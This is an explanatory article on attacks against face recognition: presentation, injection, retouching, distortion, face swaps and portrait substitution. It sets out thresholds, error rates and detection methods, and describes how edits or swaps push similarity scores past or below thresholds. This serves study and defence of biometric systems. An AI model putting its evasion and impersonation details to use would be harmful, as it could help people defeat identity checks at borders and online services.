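# Attacks on face recognition other than morphing: image manipulation, presentation and injection

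## How face recognition works and where it can be attacked

Face recognition is the automated recognition of people from images of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, automated border gates to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search surveillance video. The software reduces a face image to a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to one computed from another image. Attackers try to make this measurement give the wrong result. They may alter a photograph before the system stores it, hold a false face up to the camera, bypass the camera and feed images directly into the system, or use stolen reference data.

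Busch, in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*, distinguishes two uses of the technology. In verification, as at passport gates and on phones, a person claims an identity, and the system compares a new image of that person with the one image on file for that identity. In identification, such as a watch-list search, the person claims no identity. The system compares the new image with many stored ones and returns the most similar if it is similar enough.

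### From the passport application to the border gate

Face recognition starts with enrolment, the step at which a system takes in a person's reference. For a passport used at an automated gate, enrolment is the passport application, and the reference is the photograph that the passport office writes to the chip. Many other systems photograph their users themselves and keep a template, a list of numbers computed from the image.

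At the gate a camera captures a second image, the probe, and software prepares both images in the same way. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes the sequence that deployed systems follow. A detector finds the face, and another routine locates five landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the picture by rotating, scaling and shifting it until those points fall on fixed positions, cuts out a small square around them (112 by 112 pixels for many networks) and discards the rest. In the paper's experiments, on photographs 256 pixels wide, the square covered about 61% of the picture and shrank a region about 199 pixels across to 112. Changes made to the file therefore reach the recognition network only if they survive the cutting and shrinking. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined thirteen published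 methods for altering photographs against recognition, and among those published after 2021 they found no readable evaluation that included the alignment step.

A neural network turns the square into an embedding, commonly a list of 512 numbers. Each embedding takes up about two kilobytes in the surveillance system of *City Sentinel* (2026). Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people until embeddings of the same person lie close together, whatever the lighting or expression, and embeddings of different people lie apart.

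The matcher then compares the two embeddings, most often by cosine similarity. Each embedding, x and y, is an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the arrows, so S depends only on their directions. S is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with three numbers instead of 512, if x = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and y = (0.6, 0, 0.8), both arrows have length 1 and the products add up to 0.36, so S = 0.36.

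Whether a similarity of 0.36 opens the gate depends on the threshold. *HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to anonymise faces, lists three thresholds for ArcFace, a widely used recognition network. It gives them as cosine distances, which are 1 minus the similarity. The equivalent minimum similarities are 0.24, 0.31 and 0.38, from loosest to strictest. The pair in the example passes the first two and fails the third.

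### What the threshold trades away

Those three settings correspond to false match rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR.

To set a threshold, testers collect images of many different people, compare them in pairs, and pick the similarity that only the permitted share of pairs exceeds. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this with 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. Small test sets cannot support strict settings. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection, supplies 3,000 different-person pairs, and *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, points out that at an FMR of 0.01% fewer than one of them should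 cross the threshold on average. (The expected number is 0.3.)

Operators choose different points on this trade-off. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, asks for an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR below 5% at automated gates, according to *Morphing Attack Potential* (2022), and *Arc2Morph* (2026) treats 0.1% as the reference point for electronic travel documents generally. *Position* cites a tighter rule from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for log-in standards, which requires an FMR of at most 0.01% and recommends an FNMR below 5%. The best current matchers meet it with an FNMR under 1%. Older matchers exceeded 5% even at the looser FMR of 0.1%, where *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) measured an FNMR of 5.1% for ArcFace, 31.8% for VGG-Face and 78.4% for DeepFace.

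A threshold that suits one set-up may be wrong for another. The ArcFace version in that 2023 test needed a threshold of about 0.50 to hold the FMR at 0.1%, twice the figure in *HYDRO*, which used different photographs. Changing only how the photographs are prepared can also change the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that MobileFace, another network, needed a threshold of 0.288 on aligned squares and 0.402 on whole photographs for an FMR of 1%. Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, and some of that likeness enters the similarity score. A similarity score, or a claim that an attack "succeeded", therefore means little unless the matcher, the preparation and the FMR are also given.

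The FMR measures accidental matches, because it is calculated from pairs of different people who are not trying to impersonate each other. At an FMR of 0.1%, roughly one stranger in a thousand could get through a gate on someone else's passport without any preparation. Only tests with attacks can show how often a prepared attacker gets through.

### Impersonation and evasion

An attacker tries either to be recognised as someone else (impersonation), which requires a similarity above the threshold, or to avoid being recognised as themselves (evasion, also called dodging in the research literature), which requires a similarity below it. The international standard *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2023) calls the impersonator a "biometric impostor" and the evader a "biometric concealer".

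Impersonation is generally harder than evasion. According to ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), an impostor typically has to get past attack detection, pass the quality checks and then match, whereas someone concealing their identity does not need to match. Evasion also works if the system fails to detect a face at all, so Parlayıcı and colleagues count that as a success. Evasion is useful mainly in identification, where a person on a watch-list wants the search to return no match. It is less useful at a passport gate, where a failed match only brings an officer over.

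A badly set threshold distorts the measured success of impersonation and evasion in opposite directions, because impersonation needs a similarity score above the threshold and evasion needs one below it. If the threshold is too low, impersonation attacks look stronger than they are and evasion attacks look weaker. When Parlayıcı and colleagues re-scored their own runs of two published impersonation methods at a corrected threshold, the success rates fell by more than half, from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

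### Where attackers can intervene

Busch reproduces a diagram of a generic biometric system with attack points at nearly every stage. Some, such as the program that makes the final decision, are targets for ordinary computer intrusion and have little to do with faces. Most research on false or altered faces concerns four other points.

**The photograph, before enrolment.** The woman in the example supplied her own passport picture and could have altered it first. Busch reports that most countries accept a printed photograph from the applicant, and some accept an upload when the holder renews. If the picture has been altered, every later comparison uses the altered version as its reference for as long as the document is valid. Not every alteration is an attack. ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025) distinguishes modification, which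 is any change to an image, including compression and beautification, from manipulation, which is intentional and leads to misrepresentation. A passport office can avoid much of the problem by taking the picture itself, under an official's supervision. Busch names Norway, Sweden and Hungary among the few European countries that do this.

Presentation attacks happen at the camera, where the attacker shows an object or an altered face, such as a print, a screen, a mask or heavy makeup. ISO/IEC explicitly exclude makeup from digital manipulation because the change happens before capture. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the software or hardware that decides whether the camera sees a genuine face. People often call it liveness detection, but ISO/IEC reserve that term for PAD methods that look for signs of a living person at the point of capture, such as a pulse or a response to a prompt.

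An injection attack targets the data stream after the camera, inserting a digital image or video in place of what the camera captured. The attacker holds nothing up to the lens, so a check for paper, glass or silicone may have nothing to find. The ISO/IEC standards on presentation attacks leave this case out because they assume a working sensor and do not cover the link between the sensor and the rest of the system.

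An intruder who reaches the database of stored references can replace one, so that the wrong person matches from then on, or copy it. A stolen template is a list of numbers, but because it records what a probe has to resemble, an attacker may try to construct a face that matches it. The template's owner cannot change their face as they would a password. Busch recalls that when NATO troops left Afghanistan in the summer of 2021, they left behind face, iris and fingerprint records, which the Taliban obtained. The standard defence is template protection, which aims to store data that nobody can use to rebuild the original image or link across databases, and that an operator can cancel and reissue. Some schemes also compare templates in encrypted form, so that the system decrypts only the resulting score.

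### Why one passport can serve two people

A morph is a face image blended from photographs of two or more people so that each of them matches it. Morphing is an attack on enrolment, in which an applicant submits the blend as an ordinary portrait and the authority issues a genuine document showing a face that belongs to neither contributor. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that two people can then travel on one passport, because a border guard sees a resemblance to either of them and a face recognition system computes a high enough similarity. A wanted person can thus cross borders under an accomplice's name without disguise. The blend works best between people of the same sex and of similar age and race, because then neither looks out of place beside the picture.

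The gate accepts the morph because its threshold has to allow for ageing, lighting and expression. In an idealised case, two unrelated people have embeddings at right angles, and a perfect morph lies midway between them, at 45 degrees to each. Its similarity to either source photograph is then the cosine of 45 degrees, about 0.71. A live probe does not perfectly match even the person's own earlier photograph. If that similarity is 0.7, the probe's similarity to the morph is about 0.5, which still exceeds all three ArcFace limits above. Real morphs miss the exact midpoint because blending two pictures does not average their embeddings, but Ngan and Grother place morphs' typical scores between those of same-person and different-person pairs. Busch notes that more accurate algorithms were more vulnerable to morphs in NIST's tests, which he attributes to their greater tolerance of variation.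 NIST's ongoing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both contributors.

### Judging an image alone or beside a live one

Single-image detection uses only the suspect picture. For morphs, the software looks for traces of blending, such as shadows around the iris, over-smooth skin or the mixed noise patterns of two cameras. Touching up the picture, or printing and scanning it, can remove some of these traces, and a different blending tool may leave different ones. Single-image detection is often the only option at the application desk, where an official may have a photograph but not the person to compare it with. Differential detection compares the suspect picture with a trusted image of the person, usually a live capture at the gate, and checks whether the two differ as a manipulated and a genuine picture of someone would. For morphs, the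 two methods are called single-image and differential morphing attack detection, abbreviated S-MAD and D-MAD. The same division applies to other manipulations, such as retouching and face swaps.

A second image gives the detector information about identity. Most differential detectors build on face recognition technology, and Ngan and Grother report that these detectors' accuracy varies less across morphing methods than that of single-image detectors, which often do very poorly on methods absent from their training data. But ten years of ageing, an injury or plastic surgery can also make a person's face differ from an old photograph, so a differential detector can mistake an honest traveller for one of the people blended into a morph.

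Differential detection depends on a trusted live image. If the traveller wears a mask, or someone injects a video into the gate's data stream, the live image is itself part of an attack. A differential detector of manipulated passport photographs therefore needs presentation attack detection (PAD) and protection against injection before it runs. PAD usually judges the live capture without a reference photograph, but many systems have extra sensors that provide data beyond the image.

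### The detector's two errors

Any attack detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm over a genuine image. The standards have separate names for these errors for presentation attacks and for morphs.

| | Presentation attacks | Morphs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-attack rate: share of attacks classed as bona fide (genuine) | APCER, attack presentation classification error rate | MACER, morphing attack classification error rate |
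| False-alarm rate: share of bona fide images or presentations classed as attacks | BPCER, bona fide presentation classification error rate | BSCER, bona fide sample classification error rate |

NIST's morph reports used BPCER until 6 June 2025, when NIST replaced it with BSCER to match the final draft of ISO/IEC 20059, the morphing standard published that August. "Sample" fits better than "presentation" because a passport photograph arrives as a print or a file, not as a face presented to a camera. BPCER in older papers on morphs refers to the same quantity.

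For presentation attacks, ISO/IEC define APCER separately for each "species" of attack instrument, meaning all the objects made by one method, such as one kind of mask cast from different faces. An example in the standard compares two detectors to show why. One stops nine species completely but misses the tenth every time, so it catches 90% of attacks overall. The other catches 85% of every species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns of the tenth species can always defeat it. According to the standard, rates measured on one set of instruments also do not carry over to another, and a second laboratory may not reproduce them.

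An impersonator who gets past the detector must still match the target's face. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attacks, again for one species, that the whole system accepts. A crude mask might get past PAD but fail at the matcher, and only the IAPAR would reflect that failure.

False alarms have several innocent causes. ISO/IEC state that PAD cannot infer intent, and that a system may be unable to tell an attacker from a person who presents their face incorrectly. Like a matcher, a detector has a threshold that trades missed attacks against false alarms, so a missed-attack rate can only be interpreted alongside the false-alarm rate at which it was measured. NIST tabulates the missed-morph rate (MACER) with the false-alarm rate (BSCER) held at 0.003, or three false alarms per thousand genuine photographs. At that rate, if ten of 10,000 passport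 applications contained a morph, a detector that caught all ten would also flag about thirty honest applicants. The number of morphs a real office receives is unknown, and Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency might set its threshold by the number of flagged photographs its staff can examine in a day.

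## Retouched and stretched photographs

Most people who edit a portrait want to look better in it, not to deceive anyone. But the edit alters the reference photo that a passport office stores, and may reduce how closely it resembles its rightful owner. A poor camera or a careless print can do the same by distorting the face. The usual result is a false non-match, in which the gate rejects an honest traveller, but someone who wants to evade recognition could make the same edits on purpose.

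*Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition* (Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch, 2019) discusses digital retouching alongside plastic surgery and cosmetics. Software can imitate the results of both and also make changes that neither can, such as moving the eyes.

### Which edits move an embedding

Beautification apps change texture and colour by smoothing the skin, removing spots and wrinkles, or lightening the rings under the eyes. They change shape by enlarging the eyes, narrowing the nose, or slimming the cheeks and chin. A single filter often makes several of these changes at once.

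Changes of shape affect a matcher more than smoothing does, probably in part because the small square image given to the recognition network is too coarse to show the pores and fine lines that smoothing removes. A narrower nose still shows in that image, because alignment rotates, shifts and resizes the face only as a whole.

The widest test of this comes from Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework*, who tried 125 filters from two American and two Chinese social media apps. They took 3,000 photographs of 1,000 people, three of each person from different days, and applied every filter to all of them. They then compared each filtered picture with unfiltered pictures of the same person from the other days, and with unfiltered pictures of everyone else. To measure how well a matcher still separated the two groups of scores, they used a quantity called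 d-prime:

d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average similarities of same-person and different-person pairs, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the scores. A larger d′ means less overlap. Without filters, the best of their five matchers had a d′ of 12.66. The five most harmful filters from one American app all warped the face drastically and lowered d′ to 4.59 on average. The five least harmful left it at 12.06, and some of these changed the picture's colours but barely altered the shape of the face.

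The number of pixels a filter changed poorly predicted how much it harmed recognition. In the same app, d′ averaged 11.37 for filters that changed 60% to 80% of the pixels, but 7.99 for filters that changed fewer than 20%. Reshaping the nose and jaw may alter only a small part of the picture yet do more harm than a tint that covers all of it.

At an FMR of 0.01%, the five most harmful filters from each American app produced an FNMR of 21.7% for one app and 75.6% for the other. The rate was 0.3% for each Chinese app. The paper prints these rates as 0.217%, 0.756% and 0.003%, which looks like a mistake. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an FMR of 0.01% puts the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the different-person average. With a d′ of 4.59, the threshold is 0.87 standard deviations below the same-person average, so about 19% of same-person scores fall below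 it. Many of the American filters distort the face for humour, and no passport office would accept the result. The Chinese filters mostly add makeup or adjust colour, so their results better represent the photos an applicant might submit.

Ozturk and colleagues avoided pictures taken with phones because phone cameras process an image before saving it. The researchers could not have separated the effect of that processing from the effect of the filter. Their figures therefore do not measure how much a camera's default retouching, which the owner of the picture does not choose, affects recognition.

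### Accuracy before and after retouching

Retouching looks more damaging in older results. Ferrara, Franco and colleagues (2013), in *On the Impact of Alterations on Face Photo Recognition Accuracy*, studied altered enrolment photographs for identity documents. According to the 2019 overview by Rathgeb and colleagues, they beautified pictures of 118 people at three strengths and ran two commercial matchers on them. The equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal, was close to zero before the edits and rose to about 2% after light retouching, 5% after medium and 17% after heavy.

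At the threshold that gives an EER of 17%, the matcher rejects 17% of heavily retouched travellers and accepts 17% of strangers. A border gate that accepts only 0.1% of strangers needs a higher threshold, so it would turn away more than 17% of the retouched travellers. However, the study made few comparisons, according to the overview.

The overview also lists a 2016 experiment by Bharati and others on 325 people and seven types of retouching. A commercial matcher ranked the right person first in every search before retouching and in 97.67% of searches after it. Rathgeb and colleagues caution that such rankings can overstate a matcher's accuracy, because a first-ranked score may still fall below the threshold of a working system. They add that some of the edits were so strong that the faces looked like dolls, which exaggerates the effect of retouching.

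In a talk at a NIST conference, Rathgeb (2020) reported that retouching with easy-to-use apps had a negligible impact on a commercial matcher. The matcher and the editing software both differed from those of 2013, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better networks and how much from gentler edits. Together with the 2025 filter results, the finding suggests that ordinary beautification now reduces accuracy only slightly, while strong changes of shape still reduce it substantially.

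### Stretched and bent faces

Careless resizing can change the shape of a face in a photograph, even without an editing app. Suppose a portrait shows eyes 60 pixels apart and a mouth 65 pixels below them, so the ratio of the two distances is 65 / 60 = 1.08. If someone stretches the picture vertically by 10%, the mouth lies 71.5 pixels below the eyes and the ratio becomes 71.5 / 60 = 1.19.

Alignment cannot undo the stretching. Rotation leaves both distances unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio is still 71.5 / 60, or 1.19. If the software puts the eyes in their standard places, the mouth ends up 6.5 pixels too low. If it instead uses least squares to spread the error over the eyes and mouth, it shrinks the picture by about 6%, which leaves the eyes 56.4 pixels apart, the mouth 67.2 pixels below them, and every feature slightly out of place. Software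 could scale height and width separately to bring the ratio back to 1.08, but it would have to do so for every face, and people with long faces would lose a trait that helps to distinguish them.

Lens distortion is harder to correct because it varies across the picture. In a simple model, a point at distance r from the centre moves to

r′ = r(1 + kr²)

A negative k gives barrel distortion, which makes straight lines bulge outwards, and a positive k gives pincushion distortion, which bends them inwards. If r is 1 at the edge of the picture and k is −0.1, a point at the edge moves inwards by 10%, and a point halfway out moves by only 2.5%. This distorts a face that fills the frame more than a small one in the middle, and no single stretch can undo the distortion.

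Standing too close to the camera has a similar effect even with a perfect lens. If a person's ears lie 10 centimetres behind the tip of the nose, a camera 30 centimetres from the tip makes the nose look a third larger relative to the ears. At a metre and a half, the difference is about 7%.

Ferrara, Franco and colleagues found that face matchers in 2013 coped with some alterations but lost considerable accuracy on others, and called for detecting the harmful ones. In a follow-up, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni stress that alterations can severely impair recognition when the reference image comes from a printed photograph instead of a live capture. When an office photographs applicants itself, it controls the camera, the distance and the file.

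Officials who accept photographs are not good at spotting distortion. Franco, Løvåsdal and Maltoni (2023), in *On the Human Ability in Detecting Digitally Manipulated Face Images*, showed 30 pairs of pictures to 235 border guards, case handlers, document examiners and other professionals. The participants knew which picture in each pair was genuine and had to decide whether the other was altered. Of the 30 pictures they judged, ten were genuine, eight had barrel or pincushion distortion, six were beautified and six were morphs.

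The participants answered 58.6% of the questions correctly. An examiner who rejected every picture would have scored 66.7%, since 20 of the 30 were altered. Beautification was the easiest alteration to see, because it leaves the skin unnaturally smooth. Geometric distortion was very difficult to see, and fewer than a third of participants judged the two hardest examples correctly. Franco and colleagues explain that people easily mistake it for a slight change of pose. The alterations that officials notice most readily are therefore largely the ones that affect face recognition systems least.

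### Finding the traces

Software can look for traces that people cannot see. One source is the camera sensor. Its pixels respond slightly differently to the same light, and these differences, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), stay much the same from one picture to the next. They leave a faint pattern in every photograph:

I = I₀(1 + K) + other noise

I₀ is the image that a perfect sensor would record, and K is the small deviation of each pixel. A detector filters noise out of the photograph and subtracts the result from the original. The remainder contains the sensor pattern, mixed with other noise. The detector divides the face into cells and measures the pattern in each. Smoothing a cheek weakens the pattern there, and enlarging an eye displaces it, so the cells differ more from one another in an edited face than in an untouched one.

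In *PRNU Variance Analysis for Morphed Face Image Detection*, Debiasi, Rathgeb and colleagues (2018) used the variance across cells to find morphs. The method compares cells within one picture, so an office does not need the camera that took it or other photographs from that camera.

Rathgeb, Botaljov and colleagues (2020), in *PRNU-based detection of facial retouching*, adapted the idea to beautification. They assessed 32 apps, chose five and produced 800 retouched pictures. They also compressed the genuine pictures to the average file size of the retouched ones, because otherwise a detector might have learned to recognise compression instead of retouching. Their detector's average detection equal error rate (D-EER), the error at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally frequent, was 13.7%. At that threshold it misses about one in seven retouched pictures and wrongly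 flags about one in seven genuine ones.

Neural networks trained on texture have since done much better, though the results depend heavily on the design of the test. The 2019 overview reports a network with an accuracy above 99%, but its training and test pictures came from the same database. In *Detection of Digital Facial Retouching utilizing Face Beauty Information*, Srock, Tapia and Busch (2025) used a harder test, training a network on one collection of photographs and testing it on another. They also repeated the training six times, each time leaving out one of six apps and testing only on that app. The table gives the average D-EER over the six unseen apps for the best training run with each input.

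| What the network received | Average D-EER |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 29.86% |
| Face with a margin of 100 pixels | 20.37% |
| Face only | 12.89% |
| Fine detail of the face, from a frequency analysis | 2.69% |
| Local noise of the face | 2.17% |
| Face, fine detail and noise, with the scores combined | 1.25% |
| The same, plus two beauty scores | 1.11% |

The frequency analysis represents the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and retouching mainly alters the fine ones. The noise filter estimates each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the difference between the estimate and the actual value. Both methods discard most of the information that identifies the person and keep the part of the image that an editing app changes.

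The beauty scores come from two networks trained on human ratings of attractiveness. Both gave higher average scores to the retouched pictures than to the originals for all six apps, but the scores add little to the noise features.

The lowest figures are somewhat optimistic. Srock and colleagues chose the weights for combining the scores by minimising the error on the test pictures. The 2.17% for local noise does not depend on those weights, but it is the best of several training runs, and the same network with a different learning rate gave 11.95%. The six apps come from a collection published in 2020. Srock and colleagues leave AI-based retouching to future work, so the results do not cover software that generates new skin instead of smoothing the old. Printing and scanning would add to the difficulty because they smooth the texture these methods depend on.

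For differential detection, the software extracts the same features from the portrait and from a trusted live image, and a classifier compares them. Srock and colleagues cite a differential detector from 2020 with a D-EER of about 2% on apps used in its training and just under 10% on an unseen one. That is worse than their own single-image result. A second image helps less here than it does against morphs because a beautified face still belongs to the same person.

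A live image offers two advantages. It can expose a stretch, because a portrait with a ratio of 1.19 could be compared with a live face with a ratio of 1.08, provided the person looks straight at the camera. Differential detectors can also work with embeddings, which are deep face representations. *Effects of Image Compression on Face Image Manipulation Detection* (Rathgeb, 2021) found that retouching detectors built on these representations were highly robust to compression.

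Embeddings also retain more evidence of an edit than the matching results suggest. Ozturk and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell from an embedding which of 20 filters, if any, a photo had. It was right every time for the filters from the American apps and 83% to 89% of the time for those from the Chinese apps, even though the Chinese filters hardly affected matching.

### Right about the edit, wrong about the intent

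A retouching detector checks whether a picture was changed, but a passport office may want to know whether someone is trying to deceive it. Srock and colleagues note that a photo studio may retouch a passport picture without telling the customer, who then submits it in good faith. Some edits also make a picture more faithful. Rathgeb and colleagues mention in their overview that people use beautification apps to reduce the distortion caused by front-facing phone cameras.

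As a hypothetical example, suppose that 500 of 10,000 applicants submit retouched pictures and that five of those 500 mean to evade recognition. A detector that misses 1.1% of retouched pictures and wrongly flags 1.1% of untouched ones would flag about 495 retouched pictures and 105 untouched ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged applicants would be attackers. Better detection of edits would remove the 105 false alarms, but about 490 innocent applicants who retouched their pictures would still be flagged.

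The look and strength of an edit don't show whether it was meant as an attack. A grotesque filter may be a joke, while *AuraMask* (2026) describes a method for developing filters that people find pleasing and that defeat face recognition. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Digital Face Manipulation and Detection* (2022), Majumdar, Agarwal and colleagues class retouching as unintentional alteration and deepfakes as intentional. That describes how people usually use the two techniques, but it doesn't establish intent in a particular case.

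A detector could at least identify the kind of edit. *RetouchingFFHQ* (2023) provides 500,000 images for training such detectors, with labels for skin smoothing, face whitening, eye enlarging and face lifting, and for the strength of each. An office could then accept photographs with smoothed skin but refuse those with enlarged eyes. Advertising laws in Israel and France make a similar distinction. They have required labels on retouched pictures since 2014 and 2017 respectively, but the 2019 overview notes that smoothed skin, removed blemishes and other minor edits are exempt.

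### Reject the picture or tolerate the edit

An office that rejects every edited portrait does not have to prove intent. It asks for a new photograph, which takes the applicant a little time, whereas a bad reference photograph may cause trouble at every gate until the passport expires. Edits also interfere with other checks. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real images that a detector called forged from 27.1% to 39.3%, and heavy brightening of the face raised the share of forgeries that it missed from 21.7% to 35.0%. A detector of more serious manipulation will therefore work less well if retouched portraits are common in an office's files.

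The opposite policy is to accept the picture and rely on the matcher. The 2020 and 2025 results support this for mild edits, which hardly affect the matcher. For stronger edits, Ozturk and colleagues trained a linear map for each filter that estimates the embedding of the unfiltered face from that of the filtered one. They used 700 people for training and 200 others for testing. At an FMR of 0.01%, the FNMR for the worst filters of one American app fell from 21.7% to 1.5%. For the other app it fell from 75.6% to 39.1%, which is still far too high for a gate. The method also requires knowing which filter was used, and a passport applicant may have used one that nobody has modelled.

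According to Busch, tolerance also makes matchers more vulnerable to morphs. The evidence therefore gives an office little reason to refuse a portrait for smooth skin alone. There is better reason to refuse one with altered proportions, whoever altered them, because they lower the similarity score and the official at the desk will probably miss them.

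## Swapped and generated faces

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head, whereas a retouched face still belongs to the same person. *Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Kong, Wang and Li, 2023) traces the idea to an 1860 picture that joins Abraham Lincoln's head to the body of the politician John Calhoun. Neural networks can now swap faces from a single photograph in less than a second. They can also animate a photograph and generate faces of people who do not exist.

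### From two pictures to one face

A face swap uses two pictures. The source supplies the identity. The target is the picture that receives the face, and it supplies everything else, including the pose, expression, lighting, hair and background. In an impersonation, the victim is the person in the source.

Li, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *FaceShifter*, describe one such system. A ready-made face recognition network first turns the source into an embedding, which retains the person's identity but little of the pose or lighting. A second network describes the target in a set of maps, from coarse to fine, which preserve the position of each feature. A generator then builds the new face in layers and combines the two descriptions in each layer:

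h = (1 − M) · A + M · I

A is the value the target's attributes would produce at a given position, I is the value the source's identity would produce there, and M is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network computes for that position. Where M is 0.9, nine-tenths of the combined value comes from the identity. In the middle layers of the trained network, the identity had the most weight around the eyes, the mouth and the outline of the face.

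The last layer decodes the result into pixels, and the software blends the new face into the target picture. Older programs generated only the inner face and pasted it in through a soft-edged mask, so the target's jaw and cheeks remained. Li and colleagues also generate the face's outline and use another network to restore whatever covered the target's face, such as hair or glasses.

Newer systems use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise. *DiffSwap++* (Bondurant, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) cuts the face out of the target and has the model fill the gap, guided by the source's embedding and the target's facial landmarks. Most diffusion models work in many steps, but *ALADDIN* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) uses one trained to finish in a single step. It takes 0.29 seconds per picture on a data-centre processor, against 5.80 seconds for a comparable 28-step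 model. These systems work on any pair of people without further training, whereas early deepfake programs had to be trained on video of both people for each new pair.

### Why a swap matches

During training, the software measures how far each swap is from the person it should show:

L = 1 − cos(f(y), f(x))

Here x is the source, y is the swap, and f is a face recognition network that turns each into an embedding. Training adjusts the generator to reduce this quantity, called the identity loss. The cosine is the similarity score S that a matcher computes, so reducing the loss from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the similarity from 0.3 to 0.5. A developer who only wants a convincing likeness therefore also trains the generator to raise the score used to decide a match.

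The identity loss competes with other losses, which reward realism and preserving the target's pose and expression. When Shchekotov and colleagues removed the identity loss from the final stage of training, average similarity to the source fell from 0.41 to 0.21, while realism, pose and expression all improved. When Bondurant and colleagues withheld the source's embedding, the share of swaps for which a recognition network picked the right person out of 1,000 sources fell from 78.8% to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing.

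An attacker rarely knows which network a matcher uses, so Shchekotov and colleagues scored swaps with a network not used in training. The average scores of two earlier systems fell from 0.64 to 0.39 and from 0.58 to 0.42, so part of their apparent success was specific to the network used to train them. The average for Shchekotov and colleagues' own system fell only from 0.51 to 0.48. All three lower averages still exceed 0.38, the strictest ArcFace limit in *HYDRO*, but limits differ between networks and an average doesn't show how many swaps fall short.

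For *FaceSwapGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 source faces with ten target pictures to make 1,000 swaps with each of two methods. Three research matchers accepted between 81.3% and 99.7% of the swaps as the source person, and three commercial services accepted between 91.6% and 99.9%. The researchers then altered the source photographs slightly, so that a recognition network would misread the identity, and made the swaps again. The commercial services accepted at most 6.7% of these. Alterations designed to spoil the look of the swap were far less effective, and one service still accepted more than 70% of the swaps and another more than 80%. The match evidently depends on the identity features and survives visible damage to the picture.

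These results overstate the attacker's success in one respect, because they compare each swap with the photograph it came from, whereas a real system holds a different photograph of the victim. If the swap has a similarity of 0.48 to its source photograph, and that photograph has a similarity of 0.7 to the stored reference, an idealised estimate of the similarity between swap and reference is 0.48 × 0.7, or about 0.34. That passes the two looser ArcFace thresholds but fails the strictest. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) sets out a sounder test design, which gives each of five recognition networks its own threshold based on its false acceptance rate.

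### Driven, edited and invented faces

*DeepFakes and Beyond* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) divided face manipulation into identity swaps, expression swaps, attribute manipulation and entire face synthesis. It treated morphing separately, as a technique that was then less popular. Later surveys keep the four categories.

Expression swapping, now more often called reenactment, transfers one person's expressions and movements to another person's face. The face keeps its identity, so a video made from a photograph of the victim should still match the victim. The attacker can make the victim appear to blink or turn their head when a remote identity check requires it, which is impossible with a still photograph, but must also find a way to get the video into the system.

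Attribute editing changes traits such as age, hair, skin colour or glasses, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026). It is of little help to an impersonator because it makes a face look less like the original. Like strong retouching, it might be more useful to someone who wants to evade recognition.

A wholly synthetic face belongs to nobody, so it cannot be used to impersonate anyone, and Kong and colleagues regard synthesis and attribute editing as mostly beneficial. That judgement fits attacks on an existing reference better than enrolment. An online service that accepts a synthetic face creates an account for a person who does not exist. No victim will notice or complain, and a search for duplicate customers will find no earlier photograph. The same face is of little use for a passport, because no traveller's face will match it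 at the gate.

Detection researchers now also use "entire face synthesis" for any picture or video in which a generator produced the whole frame, regardless of who appears in it. Given one frame of a real recording, a current video generator can continue it with the same person speaking. The result serves much the same purpose as a reenactment, but it lacks the pasted region that some detectors are trained to find.

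### A new portrait in an old document

In portrait substitution, the forger takes an image of a genuine identity document and replaces the photograph, usually to match whoever will appear in front of the camera. The forger does not alter the face itself, and the name, number and date of birth remain those of the real holder.

*IDNet* (2024), a collection of artificial identity documents for training detectors, includes documents with substituted portraits as well as morphed ones. The paper cites industry studies reporting that most attacks on digital identity documents on online platforms in 2023 were cheap to produce, and gives portrait substitution as an example. The substituted pictures often come from a phone or computer camera and do not meet the document's photographic standards, so wrong framing or lighting can reveal the forgery before any forensic analysis.

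A passport chip allows a much stronger test. When a state issues a passport, it computes a hash of the portrait file, a short code that changes completely if a single pixel changes. It signs this hash, along with the hashes of the chip's other contents, using a private key that only the state holds. A border gate recomputes the hash from the portrait on the chip, compares it with the signed one and verifies the signature with the state's public certificate.

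A forger who writes a new portrait to the chip can compute a new hash but cannot sign it, so verification fails. If the forger instead replaces only the printed picture, or the picture in a scan, it will not match the signed portrait on the chip, which is the one the gate uses.

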